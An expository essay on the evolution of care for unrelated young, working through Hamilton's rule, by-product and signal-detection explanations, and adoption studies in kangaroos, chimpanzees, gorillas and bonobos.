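# Why evolved care extends to unrelated dependents in humans and other animals

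## Kin selection and the puzzle of care for unrelated young

Most young mammals cannot survive without care, and in most species the mother alone feeds and guards them. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, estimate that animals other than the parents care for young in 30 to 50 percent of mammal species. Such care is regular mostly in cooperative breeders, which routinely share the rearing of young within a group and make up only 10 to 20 percent of mammals. Biologists call care by anyone other than the mother allomaternal care, and they call the caregiver, male or female, an allomother. The most demanding form is adoption, in which one main caregiver looks after another's young as a parent would, over a long period.

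Much of this care goes to relatives, which evolutionary theory explains by kin selection, natural selection that favours helping relatives because they carry copies of the helper's genes. But chimpanzees, vampire bats, kangaroos, dolphins and many people have also raised unrelated young. An animal that gives milk, food and time to a stranger's infant appears to help pass on another animal's genes rather than its own. The puzzle is why natural selection has not removed this behaviour.

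### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William D. Hamilton worked out the logic of kin selection in the 1960s, although the name, as *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* records, came from John Maynard Smith. A gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread even if the helper has fewer offspring as a result, provided that the relatives gain enough and are likely enough to carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule states the condition:

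rb > c

Here r is relatedness, or how much more likely than chance the two individuals are to share a gene by descent. It is 0.5 between parent and child or between full siblings, 0.125 between first cousins, and 0 between non-kin. The number of offspring the recipient gains is b, and the number the helper loses is c.

Suppose an orphan has a 0.2 chance of surviving alone and a 0.8 chance if an adult adopts it, and that an orphan who survives leaves one offspring on average. The benefit of adoption, b, is then 0.6 offspring. Suppose also that the caregiver loses 0.1 offspring, perhaps because it breeds a little later. If the orphan is the caregiver's full sibling, rb is 0.3, three times the caregiver's loss, and selection favours adoption. If the orphan is a first cousin, rb is 0.075, slightly less than the loss, and selection does not favour adoption. For an unrelated orphan, rb is zero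 however much the orphan gains. With these numbers, the break-even relatedness is about 0.17, between that of a half-sibling and a first cousin.

Whether adopting the cousin satisfies Hamilton's rule depends on how the cost and benefit are counted. One could instead count the saved orphan and the caregiver's lost offspring as two young animals and weight each by its relatedness to the caregiver. The benefit is then 0.125 × 0.6, or 0.075, and the cost is only 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so adoption satisfies the rule. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* weighted the cost in this way. It found that helping at another pair's nest cut the helper's survival rate by 0.23. That came to about 0.06 lost male recruits (sons that survive to join the breeding population), and multiplying by the helper's relatedness of 0.48 to its own recruits gave a cost of 0.0287. The helper's average relatedness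 to the brood was only 0.16, but a brood held about nine chicks, and the study's figures give a benefit of roughly 0.048. When the cost and benefit are close, a claim that adoption does or does not satisfy Hamilton's rule needs to specify how they were counted.

Okasha and Martens note in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (2016) that Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits add up, which is not always true. Two allomothers who could each raise an orphan's chance of survival by 0.6 cannot raise it by 1.2 together, and what the second one contributes depends on what the first has already done.

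Neither refinement explains care for a stranger. *The inclusive fitness controversy* makes explicit that the rule in its most general form still holds when r is zero. It then reduces to 0 > c, which means that helping spreads only if it leaves the helper better off. Either the caregiver gets enough back over its lifetime to make c negative, or selection never favoured care for strangers as such and the behaviour comes along with something that selection did favour.

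### Why care evolved and what sets it off

Choosing between these possibilities requires distinguishing why a behaviour evolved from what triggers it in a particular animal. When a mouse carries a squeaking pup back to the nest, the pup's call and smell trigger the behaviour, but it evolved because it helped offspring survive, so mothers that retrieved their pups left more descendants. Jamieson and Kohl argue that such infant cues act on brain circuits that parents and non-parents share, and that species differ in who provides care mainly because physiology and social setting recruit these circuits differently. If they are right, adults that are not parents already have most of what they need to provide parental care.

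A behaviour can therefore be triggered in many situations where it does not serve the function it evolved for. A caregiver may look after an unrelated infant without gaining reproductively and without mistaking the infant for its own. Razik, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat*, observe that adoption may be rewarding to the adopter even when it does not help the adopter reproduce, giving human adoption of unrelated children as an example.

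Triggers matter even more because no animal perceives relatedness directly, so it has to rely on kin cues, which are signs that usually accompany kinship. According to *Does the Structure of Female Rhesus Macaque Coo Calls Reflect Relatedness*, the two most likely mechanisms are familiarity through earlier association and phenotype matching, in which the animal compares another's smell, voice or looks with a template taken from itself or a known relative. Location can also be a cue. If an animal's young never leave the nest, any young in the nest are almost certainly its own.

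Experiments can separate kinship from the cues animals use to recognise it. *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis* reports an experiment that paired females with males who were either related or unrelated to them, and either familiar or unfamiliar. Every female paired with an unfamiliar male produced a litter and none paired with a familiar male did, with no detectable effect of kinship. The experiment tested mating, so the result does not carry over directly to infant care, but it does show animals treating relatives as non-kin when the usual sign of kinship is missing. Some cues identify relatives on only one side of the family. *Male rhesus macaques use vocalizations to distinguish female maternal, but not paternal, kin from non-kin* found that males could recognise relatives on their mother's side by voice but not those on their father's. In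 humans, *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* compared full, half and step-siblings and found that having lived together influenced the relationship more than genetic relatedness did.

An unrelated infant that presents the right cues may receive care that evolved for kin. How often this happens depends on which cues a species uses. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb soon after giving birth, so she is far harder to fool than a bird that feeds any gaping chick in its nest.

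### Explanations in which the caregiver gains

In *Infant adoptions in wild bonnet macaques (Macaca radiata)*, Anand, Balakrishna and colleagues (2022) list the candidate explanations for allomaternal care, including kin selection, practice for motherhood, reciprocity, gaining a future ally, access to mates and what they call misplaced reproductive function. Several can apply at once. For example, a young female that carries her orphaned sister helps a relative and may also be learning to mother.

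If adopters benefit by gaining practice as mothers, most should be young females without offspring of their own, and their later infants should survive better as a result. Which infant they adopt should hardly matter. The evidence on adopters' age and experience differs between species. King, Forsyth and colleagues (2015), in *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, found that only one of eleven adoptive mothers was young and raising her first offspring. By contrast, they note that adoptive mothers among northern elephant seals are typically young and inexperienced.

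Reciprocity or future alliance can explain this care only if someone repays the caregiver, either the infant once grown or another parent. Adopters should then prefer infants that will still be around to repay them, which in many species means the sex that stays in its birth group. Razik and colleagues point out that most adaptive explanations share this prediction, and that nobody has clearly shown the pattern. Researchers studying orphans adopted by chimpanzees in the Taï forest suggested that a male might grow up to be an ally, but they proposed no comparable benefit from adopting a female.

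Adults may also benefit from helping because it increases the size of the group. If a larger group is safer, or if the young later become helpers, an adult gains by raising any infant born into the group. We would then expect adults to care for young inside the group regardless of kinship, but not for young outside it, and the animals most likely to stay to help the most. A comparison across bird species, *Direct benefits explain interspecific variation in helping behaviour among cooperatively breeding birds*, is consistent with this, although it concerns the inheritance of territory more than group size. In species where territories were scarce, about 30 percent of subordinates inherited at least part of the territory. Subordinates in those species adjusted their help to kinship much less than subordinates in other species, and they put 51 percent more into feeding the young.

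Helping can also improve an animal's chances of mating. Anand and colleagues note that male macaques that care for infants may improve their chances with the mothers. In *Best of both worlds*, a study of fairy-wrens, subordinates fed nestlings more than twice as often when the breeding pair consisted of a relative and a potential mate as when both breeders were relatives. They did not feed the nestlings at all when the pair was a potential mate and an unrelated rival. However, the prospect of mating explains care for orphans poorly, because the caregiver can no longer win the dead mother's favour. The explanation would require other females to be watching.

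The bird studies also share a limitation as evidence about adoption. Their helpers add food to a brood whose parents are alive and provide most of the care. An adopter provides nearly all the care alone, and a benefit large enough to make up for a few feeding trips may be far too small to make up for months of nursing.

### Care as a by-product, and the two errors behind it

The by-product explanation does not require the caregiver to be repaid. It holds that care for non-kin is a side effect of responses that selection favoured because they usually benefit the caregiver's own young. Selection has not made these responses more exact because an adult facing an infant can make two errors, caring for a stranger's young or rejecting its own, and a stricter test reduces the first only by increasing the second.

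A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can favour indiscriminate care. Let p be the proportion of an adult's own young among the infants it meets when it might give care. The adult's relatedness r is 0.5 to its own young and 0 to the others. Care gives any infant a benefit b of 1 and costs the adult 0.1.

An adult that cares for every infant loses 0.1 each time and gains 0.5 when the infant is its own. If a proportion p of the infants are its own, its average return per infant is 0.5p − 0.1.

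Suppose the adult can use a test that takes no effort and rejects every stranger, but also rejects 10 percent of its own young. It then cares for 0.9p of the infants it meets and gains 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from each, for an average return of 0.36p per infant met. Caring for every infant gives a higher return when 0.5p − 0.1 exceeds 0.36p, which happens when p is above 0.1/0.14, or about 0.71.

| Share of infants that are the adult's own (p) | Return from caring for all | Return from testing |
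|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The adult still loses 0.1 on every unrelated infant it raises, but the rule of caring for all infants gives it a net gain when averaged over many of them. An observer who sees only the adoption sees the loss but not the overall gain.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the adult loses 0.05 by caring for an infant instead of 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.53, because raising unrelated young takes less from the adult. If the adult loses 0.05 for each infant it tests, the threshold drops to about 0.36. A test that took nothing from the adult and never rejected its own young would do better than indiscriminate care at any p below 1. The calculation also assumes that the adult's own infant, if rejected, gets no help from anyone else, that unrelated young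 never benefit the adult in return, and that raising them takes nothing away from the adult's other young. This last assumption is doubtful for any species that can nurse only one infant at a time.

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling apart things that look alike, gives the same result in general form. In *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, the best decision depends on the evidence, how common each kind of case is, and the consequences of right and wrong answers. Duncan, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) built a related model in *The evolution of indiscriminate altruism in a cooperatively breeding mammal* for meerkats, which help pups in their group with little regard to how closely related they are. In the model, indiscriminate help did better than discrimination when most group members were close relatives and the animals made errors in judging relatedness. Banded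 mongooses do not match their care to relatedness either, but *Biased escorts* offers a different reason. A pup that advertised its kinship to some adults would reveal to the others that it was less related to them, and might suffer as a result.

Every season, birds that cuckoos exploit risk ejecting their own eggs or keeping a cuckoo's. In *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, the warblers threw out most eggs that looked unlike their own but accepted every egg from another reed warbler, even before they had laid any themselves. The researchers think that ejecting one's own egg by mistake may do more harm than keeping a doubtful one, though they allow that the birds might instead be matching eggs to a remembered or inborn template.

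The kangaroo study is the fullest test in a wild mammal. King and colleagues followed marked eastern grey kangaroos in an Australian national park for six years, and 11 of 326 young (3 percent) were adopted. Genetic markers put the average relatedness between adopter and young at −0.03, effectively zero, so kin selection cannot explain the adoptions. Four of the adoptions came from two pairs of mothers that had exchanged young. These exchanges were probably not reciprocity, because the mothers in the pairs that could be checked spent little time near each other and had little chance to track whether care was returned. All the adopters were already producing milk. Of the factors the researchers tested, only the density of females with large pouch young predicted adoption, as expected if adoptions are mix-ups.

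Kangaroo mothers normally check a young animal by sniffing it before letting it into the pouch. King and colleagues suspect that adoptions happen when something alarms the group and a mother that stopped to sniff would risk losing her own offspring. In the calculation, this would raise the loss from checking. Nobody saw this happen, so it remains a conjecture. The mothers also refused twelve orphans aged 12 to 17 months and were generally aggressive towards them, although these were older than the adopted young, which had changed mothers at 7 to 11 months. Four adopters lost their own pouch young, a far greater loss than the 0.1 in the example.

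### How common adoption is, and how little single cases prove

Adoption is usually said to occur in about 120 mammal species. The figure comes from a 1982 review by the biologist Marianne Riedman, and later authors differ on what it counts. Razik and colleagues cite it for adoption, in groups from marsupials and shrews to elephants, whales and bats. King and colleagues cite it for allomaternal care of any kind, including guarding and grooming, and describe adoption itself as rare. If they are right, adoption was known in at most about 120 species at the time. Either way, the figure counts species in which the behavior has been reported, and a report of one animal can be enough to include a species.

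For most species, nobody knows how often adults adopt the orphans they meet. Orphans are scarce, and those that die unseen leave no record. Razik and colleagues report that Gerald Wilkinson watched wild vampire bats for more than 400 hours and never saw a female nurse another's pup. Every known adoption in that species took place in captivity. Observers can also miss adoptions. Three of the eleven in kangaroos were detected only because a young animal's DNA did not match that of the female it was following. Definitions of adoption differ too. Anand and colleagues counted an orphaned macaque as adopted if it received daily care until it died or the study ended, and one of their five cases lasted about a week. Studies of apes, which require at least two months, would have excluded that case.

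Even a well-documented adoption supports only modest conclusions. Near Mikura Island in Japan, researchers saw a young female dolphin with an orphaned calf on all 18 observation days over about four months, and milk leaked from her mammary slit. *A wild Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin adopts a socially and genetically distant neonate* reports that five years of records showed no significant kinship or social tie between her and the dead mother. This shows that adoption can happen without either, but not whether the female was practising maternal care, had responded to the calf's cues as a mother would, or stood to gain in some other way. *A Leopard Cub (Panthera pardus kotiya) Adopted by Kin and Non‐Kin Leopardesses* classes one female's adoption of an unrelated cub as reciprocal altruism, although the researchers had never seen her interact with the cub's mother, grandmother or aunt. Supporting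 that label would require evidence that leopards that adopt receive more help afterwards than leopards that do not, which a single adoption cannot provide.

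## Chimpanzees that adopt orphans

In *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees*, Boesch, Bolé and colleagues (2010) reported 18 adoptions from 27 years of observation of three chimpanzee communities in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire. Researchers need a long record like this from one population to learn whether adopters tend to be relatives and whether adoption helps orphans survive. Boesch and colleagues wrote the paper partly in response to experiments on captive chimpanzees, from which other researchers had concluded that the species is indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members.

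Boesch and colleagues counted a case as adoption only if, for at least two months, an adult treated an orphan as a chimpanzee mother treats her young. The adult had to stay with the orphan permanently, wait for it during travel, protect it in conflicts and share food with it. Adults at Taï do not normally wait for others' young or react when those young whimper at being left behind, so observers could recognise an adopter fairly easily.

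### What adopters did and what it cost them

The infant Gia lost her mother at the age of two and a half. Ten months later, an adult male named Porthos adopted her, and he looked after her for 17 months, until he died of anthrax. Taï chimpanzees walk about 8 km a day, and Porthos carried Gia on his back even during dangerous encounters with neighbouring communities.

Victor's mother died in late December 2008, and Fredy, the third-ranking male in the same community, adopted the infant within days. Fredy shared his nest with Victor every night and carried him on all long journeys. One day in February, he spent just over two hours cracking 196 nuts and gave Victor pieces of 79 percent of them. Christophe Boesch described Fredy bridging gaps between trees with his body so that Victor could reach fruit, in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's press release *Altruism in forest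 chimpanzees* (2010). Victor died after seven months.

Two females nursed infants who were orphaned before they were 20 months old. Malibu took on Nabu when Nabu was ten days old and kept her alive for two and a half years. Tita looked after another infant, Totem, for more than four years.

Adopters also risked trouble with other adults. Ulysse, a middle-ranking male, gave up both of his orphans as rival males increasingly harassed them. He had looked after Brando, an unrelated male, for 1.4 years and Bonnie, whom Boesch and colleagues presume to have been his younger sister, for only three months. Nobody has worked out how many offspring any of these adopters lost through caring for an orphan, which is the cost in Hamilton's rule.

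The males cared for orphans with little obvious preparation. Fathers at Taï play with their own offspring more than with other youngsters and groom them slightly more, but researchers have seen no other clear paternal behaviour from them. Yet in four of the seven pairs of an orphan and an adult male who was not its brother, the male carried the orphan on his back, and in two of the seven they shared a night nest. The males may have learned something from their own infancy and from watching mothers for years, but they did not need to have raised young before.

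### How many of the adopters were unrelated

The 18 adoptions involved 16 young, because Bonnie had three adopters in succession. The Taï study's case list gives the adopters' relationships as follows.

| Adopter's relationship to the orphan | Adoptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Older sibling | 4 | Field records; two of the brothers were only presumed brothers |
| Father | 1 | Genetic test |
| Unrelated adult male | 3 | Genetic test |
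| Unrelated adult female | 1 | No test reported |
| Female friend of the dead mother | 3 | Possibly unrelated; no test reported |
| Unknown | 6 | None |

Boesch and colleagues write that adult males other than brothers adopted six orphans. They could test relatedness in four of these cases, and found that three of the males were unrelated to the orphans they adopted and one was the father. However, their case list contains seven such adoptions, which leaves three males of unknown kinship rather than two.

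The genetic test was also better at excluding fathers than other relatives. The three males shared no variant with the orphans at two to four of the sites examined. A father and his offspring share at least one variant at every site, barring mutation and laboratory error, so these mismatches rule out fatherhood. They are weaker evidence against an uncle or a half-brother, who can easily share no variant with the orphan at a few sites. Most pairs of animals in a chimpanzee community are unrelated, so close kinship is unlikely in any one doubtful case, but adopters are not a random sample of the community and this reasoning may not apply to them.

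### Two comparisons that found no difference

Boesch and colleagues recorded 36 cases in which a young chimpanzee lost its mother and survived for more than two months. Their table adds up to 35, with 18 adopted and 17 not, and they do not explain the missing case.

Orphans with a close relative in the group were no more likely to be adopted than orphans without one (p = 0.46). This does not rule out kin selection, because relatives may still have been more willing than other adults to take on a particular orphan. Testing that would require comparing each adopter with the adults who could have adopted the same orphan and did not.

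Adopted orphans were also not significantly more likely than other orphans to be alive two years after their mother's death (p = 0.54). Boesch and colleagues attribute this to the very high death rate at Taï, where disease killed adopted and unadopted young alike. Ali, for example, had spent five years with the top-ranking male, Brutus, and was growing into a healthy adolescent when he died in an Ebola outbreak. The comparison also omits the most vulnerable orphans. 22 unweaned infants, on average less than two years old, disappeared along with their mothers, and a few more died within a couple of weeks, before another chimpanzee could have adopted them.

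Adoption can also benefit orphans in ways other than survival. Boesch and colleagues note that orphans' physical development can lag by up to six years, whereas adopted orphans may grow almost normally. *Maternal effects on offspring growth indicate post-weaning juvenile dependence in chimpanzees* found that mothers still influence how much muscle their young put on after weaning. According to *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos*, male chimpanzees that lose their mothers after weaning but before maturity reproduce later and less successfully than other males. An adopter might reduce these harms without changing how many orphans are alive after two years.

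### At Sonso, older siblings stepped in first

Hobaiter, Schel and colleagues (2014), in *'Adoption' by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees*, found a different pattern in the Sonso community of Uganda's Budongo Forest. Between 1991 and 2012, eleven chimpanzees under the age of 12 lost their mothers. Six of them were three pairs of maternal siblings. In each pair, the older one, aged 9 to 11, immediately began caring for the younger one, aged 4 to 6. No adult helped them, although adults had plenty of opportunity. The only unrelated adopter was a female of about 30, who took on a four-year-old with no siblings after the orphan had gone 11 months without consistent care.

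The other four found no caregiver. Two disappeared along with their mothers. The remaining two were Pascal, a ten-year-old male, and his four-year-old sister, Polina. Pascal had been spending his days with the adult males for several years and seldom saw Polina. He did not look after her, and she disappeared less than two years after their mother died.

Hobaiter and colleagues then combined their cases with published records from Taï and two sites in Tanzania, Gombe and Mahale. Unlike the Taï researchers, they set out to count siblings under 12 as caregivers. Their totals include two cases in which the mother was only temporarily missing.

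| Site | Sibling under 12 | Sibling 12 or older | Other relative | Non-kin adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonso | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gombe | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mahale | no data | no data | no data | 4 |
| Taï | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

Non-kin adults made up 20 of the 36 caregivers, and 13 of the 20 were at Taï. Hobaiter and colleagues classed any adult with no known relationship to the orphan as non-kin, so the 13 include all six Taï adopters of unknown kinship. Only three of the 13 had been tested for relatedness. The records therefore contain at most 20 unrelated caregivers.

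Unrelated chimpanzees did not, however, adopt orphans that had an older maternal sibling in the group. This held in all 16 such cases, including 11 in which the only such sibling was immature. Siblings began to provide care after an average of 0.3 months, and other caregivers after 5.2 months. The delay among other caregivers varied widely. Fredy adopted Victor within days, while two females at Taï adopted orphans only after a year and a half.

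Kin selection predicts sibling care, but a shared childhood seems to prompt it. Maternal siblings travel together and sleep near each other until they become independent. Siblings who share only a father are just as closely related, but they generally treat each other as unrelated chimpanzees do. Hobaiter and colleagues found no case in which one adopted another, though they may have missed some because paternity records are incomplete. Pascal and Polina, close relatives who no longer spent much time together, fit the same pattern. Hobaiter and colleagues conclude that social bonds matter more than biological relatedness in triggering care. Kin selection could still explain why this trigger evolved, because growing up beside the same mother is a reliable sign of kinship in chimpanzees.

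The Sonso data are weak evidence that care helps orphans survive. All seven orphans with a caregiver or a sibling partner survived, compared with one of the four without (p = 0.024). But three of the seven were the older siblings, who gave the care, and two of the four disappeared with their mothers and may have died at the same time. Leaving out those two raises the p-value to 0.22. Across the four sites, only the orphan's age predicted whether it lived for another year. Of those aged four or older, 95 percent did, compared with 42 percent of younger ones. Neither the caregiver's age nor whether the caregiver was a sibling made a detectable difference. Every orphan in that analysis had a caregiver, so it cannot show how orphans without one would have fared.

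### Did leopards make the Taï chimpanzees more caring?

Unrelated adults adopt orphans more often at Taï than at the East African sites, and Boesch and colleagues suggest that this is because Taï has many leopards. In their view, frequent attacks produced strong solidarity within groups, with chimpanzees tending the injured and driving off leopards together, and this concern for group members then spread to new situations, including the care of orphans. If so, care for orphans is a by-product of selection for mutual aid among adults rather than for parental care.

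Sonso seems to support this, since researchers there have had no confirmed leopard sighting since 1992 and have seen only one unrelated adopter. But the sites differ in many other ways, and the numbers are small. If all six adopters of unknown kinship at Taï are counted as unrelated, non-kin adults adopted in 13 of the 35 cases there, compared with one of the 11 orphans at Sonso. Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.13 for that difference. The two teams also counted orphans differently, as the Taï total leaves out those that died or disappeared within two months.

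The three Taï communities provide a better comparison, and it does not support the leopard explanation. In the North community, 13 of 18 cases ended in adoption, against 4 of 9 in the East community and 1 of 8 in the South. Counting Bonnie only once lowers the North figure to 11 of 16, still far above the South. These communities live in the same forest and presumably face similar leopards. Attacks may have varied by place and decade, but Boesch and colleagues do not compare the communities' losses to leopards, and their explanation would require that comparison.

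Chimpanzees also care for the injured where there are no leopards. In *Self-directed and prosocial wound care, snare removal, and hygiene behaviors*, Freymann and colleagues (2025) documented chimpanzees at Sonso and in the neighbouring Waibira community licking others' wounds, applying chewed plants to them and removing a snare. They did this for non-kin as well as kin. Snares set by poachers and hunters injure chimpanzees in Budongo, so this evidence is compatible with a broader version of the hypothesis, in which any frequent danger encourages care. But that version would have to explain why so few chimpanzees at Sonso adopted unrelated orphans.

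A high death rate could explain part of the difference without any extra solidarity. It creates more orphans, so observers have more adoptions to record, though this alone would not raise the proportion that unrelated adults adopt. It also kills older siblings, and if siblings are usually the first to adopt, more orphans will be left to unrelated adults. A fair test would compare only orphans with no living older maternal sibling, at Taï and elsewhere, but the published totals do not list these orphans separately.

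Hobaiter and colleagues offer another explanation. Taï communities are unusually cohesive, and most members are in frequent contact, so an orphan there may already know many unrelated adults well. At Sonso it would have to build such a relationship from nothing, which could explain the 11-month delay. Predators might be one reason chimpanzees stay close together, in which case leopards would affect adoption only indirectly.

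Evidence from within one community suggests that existing relationships matter for adoption. A chapter on adoption in *The Chimpanzees of the Taï Forest* (2019) examined a community in which adult males often cared for orphans. Whether a male did so depended on his grooming relationship with the mother before she died, but not on his relatedness to the orphan or the orphan's sex. Three of the female adopters in the earlier Taï study had also been friends of the dead mother, and two of them began caring for the orphan within days.

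The same chapter gives evidence against two of the explanations in which the caregiver benefits. If caregivers were recruiting future allies, they should prefer male orphans, because females usually leave the community when they mature, but the chapter found no such preference. In the four-site data, too, 11 of the 20 orphans with non-kin caregivers were female. Males also did not seem to be impressing potential mates, since they were less likely to interact positively with an orphan when more females were nearby.

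The effect of a male's bond with the mother is harder to determine. A male who often groomed her also spent time near her infant, so he may have been responding to a familiar youngster and not to the loss of a friend. Separating these explanations would require cases in which the male knew the infant well but not the mother, or the reverse. A mother's friendships could also benefit her infant before any adoption. According to a Duke University summary of more than 30 years of data from Gombe, infants of well-connected females were more likely to survive. A female with twice the average sociality score had a 95 percent chance of raising her infant through its first year, compared with 75 percent for one whose score was well below average.

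Care does not require a prior bond with the mother. *Alloparenting for chimpanzee twins* (Kishimoto, Ando and colleagues, 2014) describes two-year-old twins in a Japanese zoo. An adult female with no close tie to the mother cared for one twin, a female, as much as the mother did. This twin spent less time near the mother than her brother did and could gesture for help, which may have prompted the female to help her. The mother was alive, so the female shared in the care rather than adopting the twin. Kyoto University reports that wild bonobos have adopted infants from other social groups.

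Existing relationships are the best-supported of these explanations, because researchers compared males within one community and found the predicted difference. The leopard hypothesis rests on a comparison between sites, and the differences among the Taï communities count against it. A shortage of siblings remains plausible, and both it and existing relationships could contribute.

### Later evidence from orphaned apes, including gorillas

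Siblings also adopt orphans outside the Sonso chimpanzee community. National Geographic's *Orangutan adopts little sister after their mother's death* reports that an orangutan named Rossa began treating her younger sister Ronnie as a daughter after their mother died. In the article, the anthropologist Rachna Reddy describes the case as the first published account of adoption in orangutans. Reddy had studied four adolescent male chimpanzees in Uganda that adopted their younger siblings. *An unusual incident of adoption in a wild chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) population* (2008) describes a grandmother at Gombe who adopted an infant even though its mother was still alive.

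Wild chimpanzees also help orphans without adopting them. *Early maternal loss leads to short- but not long-term effects* notes that support ranges from tolerating an orphan at a feeding site to carrying it and sharing food every day. The study found that losing a mother altered the daily pattern of cortisol, a hormone involved in the stress response, in the short term but not the long term. Support from others may have helped the orphans recover, but so may their own adjustment to life without a mother.

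In mountain gorillas, many group members provide this partial support. In *Social groups buffer maternal loss in mountain gorillas*, Morrison, Eckardt and colleagues (2021) used records from Rwanda going back to 1967 to follow 59 gorillas whose mothers had died or permanently left when their young were between two and eight years old. They found that losing a mother had no significant effect on survival, but the estimates were imprecise. Females that lost their mothers between two and four had about twice the death rate of other females, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.65 to 6.6 times. The sample also excludes infants under two, and gorillas are weaned at about 3.3 years on average.

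The researchers compared the relationships of 31 of the orphans in the six months before and after they lost their mothers. Before the loss, the orphans had spent 39 percent of their time within 2 m of their mothers. Afterwards, extra time near other gorillas more than made up for this, and their total time close to others rose by 11 percent, although physical contact fell by 31 percent. Their relationship with the group's dominant male strengthened most. The data do not show whether the orphan or the male approached the other, and most of this was company and tolerance, much less than a chimpanzee adopter provides.

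It made no difference whether the dominant male was the orphan's father. He had fathered 67 percent of the orphans whose paternity was known, so a male that accepts every youngster in his group will mostly be helping his own. This fits the by-product explanation well. Caring for infants may also help males gain mates. Morrison and colleagues cite earlier work in which the third of males that were friendliest to infants sired 5.5 times as many young as the least friendly third, after allowing for rank. This could be because females prefer caring males, or because the friendlier males shared some other quality.

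Later, in *Social adversity in early life has minimal, predominantly positive long-term consequences*, Morrison, Eckardt and colleagues (2026) examined whether the early support lasted, using 164 gorillas that had survived to at least age six. The 50 that had lost their mothers before that age were more than twice as likely to leave the group they were born in, but otherwise their social lives differed little from those of other adults. Females that stayed in their birth group seemed to have weaker relationships with males, though that estimate was uncertain. Leaving may disadvantage males, as the 2021 study cites a model in which males that disperse have half the lifetime reproductive success of those that stay. Other group members may therefore keep an orphan alive and sociable without replacing everything its mother provided.

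## Bonobos, bonnet macaques and vampire bats: adoption with and without a prior tie

At Taï, whether a male chimpanzee cared for an orphan depended on how much he and its mother had groomed each other. If adoption requires such a tie, unrelated animals should adopt only infants whose mothers they knew. Adoptions between social groups test this prediction, because the adopter has usually had little contact with the mother. A record of how the adopter and the mother interacted before she died also helps test it. Researchers in Panama obtained such a record by chance when a captive vampire bat died and left a pup.

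### Two infants from other groups at Wamba

Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues (2021), in *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group*, described two adoptions at Wamba in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Male bonobos stay in their birth group for life, while females usually leave before they mature. Neighbouring groups sometimes feed and travel together for a few days, but when they part, mothers and infants normally return to their own group.

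In April 2019, Marie, a female of about 18, had two dependent daughters, four-year-old Marina and two-year-old Margaux. That month, observers photographed a third infant in her group. They recognised her by markings on her face, fingers and foot as Flora, now about two and a half, whose mother, Fula, had visited a neighbouring group in 2017 and 2018. Nobody knows whether Fula was still alive or how she and Flora became separated.

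Marie carried Flora, slept in a nest with her, shared fruit with her and embraced her when she was distressed. Observers saw Flora suckle 15 times, and Marie probably had milk, since Margaux was only two. Marie often travelled with Flora on her belly and Margaux on her back while Marina walked. Marina whimpered and screamed when her mother refused to carry her.

The researchers noted what Marie was doing every five minutes. She was grooming one of the three young in 96 of 1,471 records: Flora in 13, Margaux in 30 and Marina in 53. Tokuyama and colleagues take this as a sign that she did not treat Flora as she treated her own daughters. But the gap between the two daughters was larger than the gap between Margaux and Flora, so something besides kinship must have affected the grooming, perhaps age or how long Marie had known each of them. The study has no comparable count of how often she nursed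 or carried each of them, which was probably a greater burden on her than grooming.

The second adopter, Chio, was between 52 and 57 years old and probably past childbearing. She had no infant with her on 28 September 2019, but four days later she was carrying Ruby, a female about three years old whose mother and birth group are unknown. Chio carried and groomed Ruby, shared food with her and slept in the same nest. Ruby once took Chio's nipple, perhaps only for comfort, since Chio may have had no milk.

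Nobody saw either group act aggressively towards the newcomers. Both infants were alive and still in their adopters' care in October 2020, 18 months after Flora's adoption and 12 months after Ruby's.

### What the genetic test leaves open

Tokuyama and colleagues compared mitochondrial DNA, which offspring inherit only from their mothers. Neither infant shared a variant with her adopter or with any other female in the adopter's group. Neither, therefore, was the child of an adopter's daughter or sister who had moved to a neighbouring group, as female bonobos often do. Chio had a daughter who left in 2013, but that daughter was not Ruby's mother.

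The test cannot detect kinship through males. Half-sisters who share only a father carry different mitochondrial DNA. If Marie and Fula were half-sisters through their father, Marie's relatedness to Flora would be 0.125, the same as first cousins. Tokuyama and colleagues doubt that such kinship prompted the adoptions, because bonobos mate with many partners and probably have trouble recognising relatives on the father's side. They may be right about what triggered the care, but whether kin selection could favour it depends on actual relatedness. Estimating that would require nuclear DNA, which comes from both parents.

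Practice for motherhood doesn't explain either adoption, because both females were already experienced mothers. Marie had nursed two daughters at once, since Margaux was born only 2.7 years after Marina, compared with an average birth interval of about 4.8 years at Wamba. Chio had raised a daughter to independence and was unlikely to give birth again.

Adoption could also have harmed Marie's reproduction much more than Chio's. Great ape mothers do not usually conceive again until they have weaned their young, so nursing Flora could have delayed Marie's next birth. Chio would not give birth again and had no dependent infant to neglect. Anand and colleagues cite a similar argument that adoption in chacma baboons probably interferes least with the reproduction of females past menopause and of females big enough to carry an infant but not yet pregnant for the first time. Selection against adoption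 will be weak when it interferes little with a female's reproduction, though this does not give her a reason to adopt.

Tokuyama and colleagues suggest that the infants might become allies. Female bonobos support one another in conflicts, sometimes across groups, and those born around Wamba tend to settle in neighbouring groups, where they still meet their old companions. Marie might live long enough to benefit from such an alliance, but Chio, in her fifties, had much less time. The researchers point out, however, that an infant attracts young females and could have improved Chio's social position immediately.

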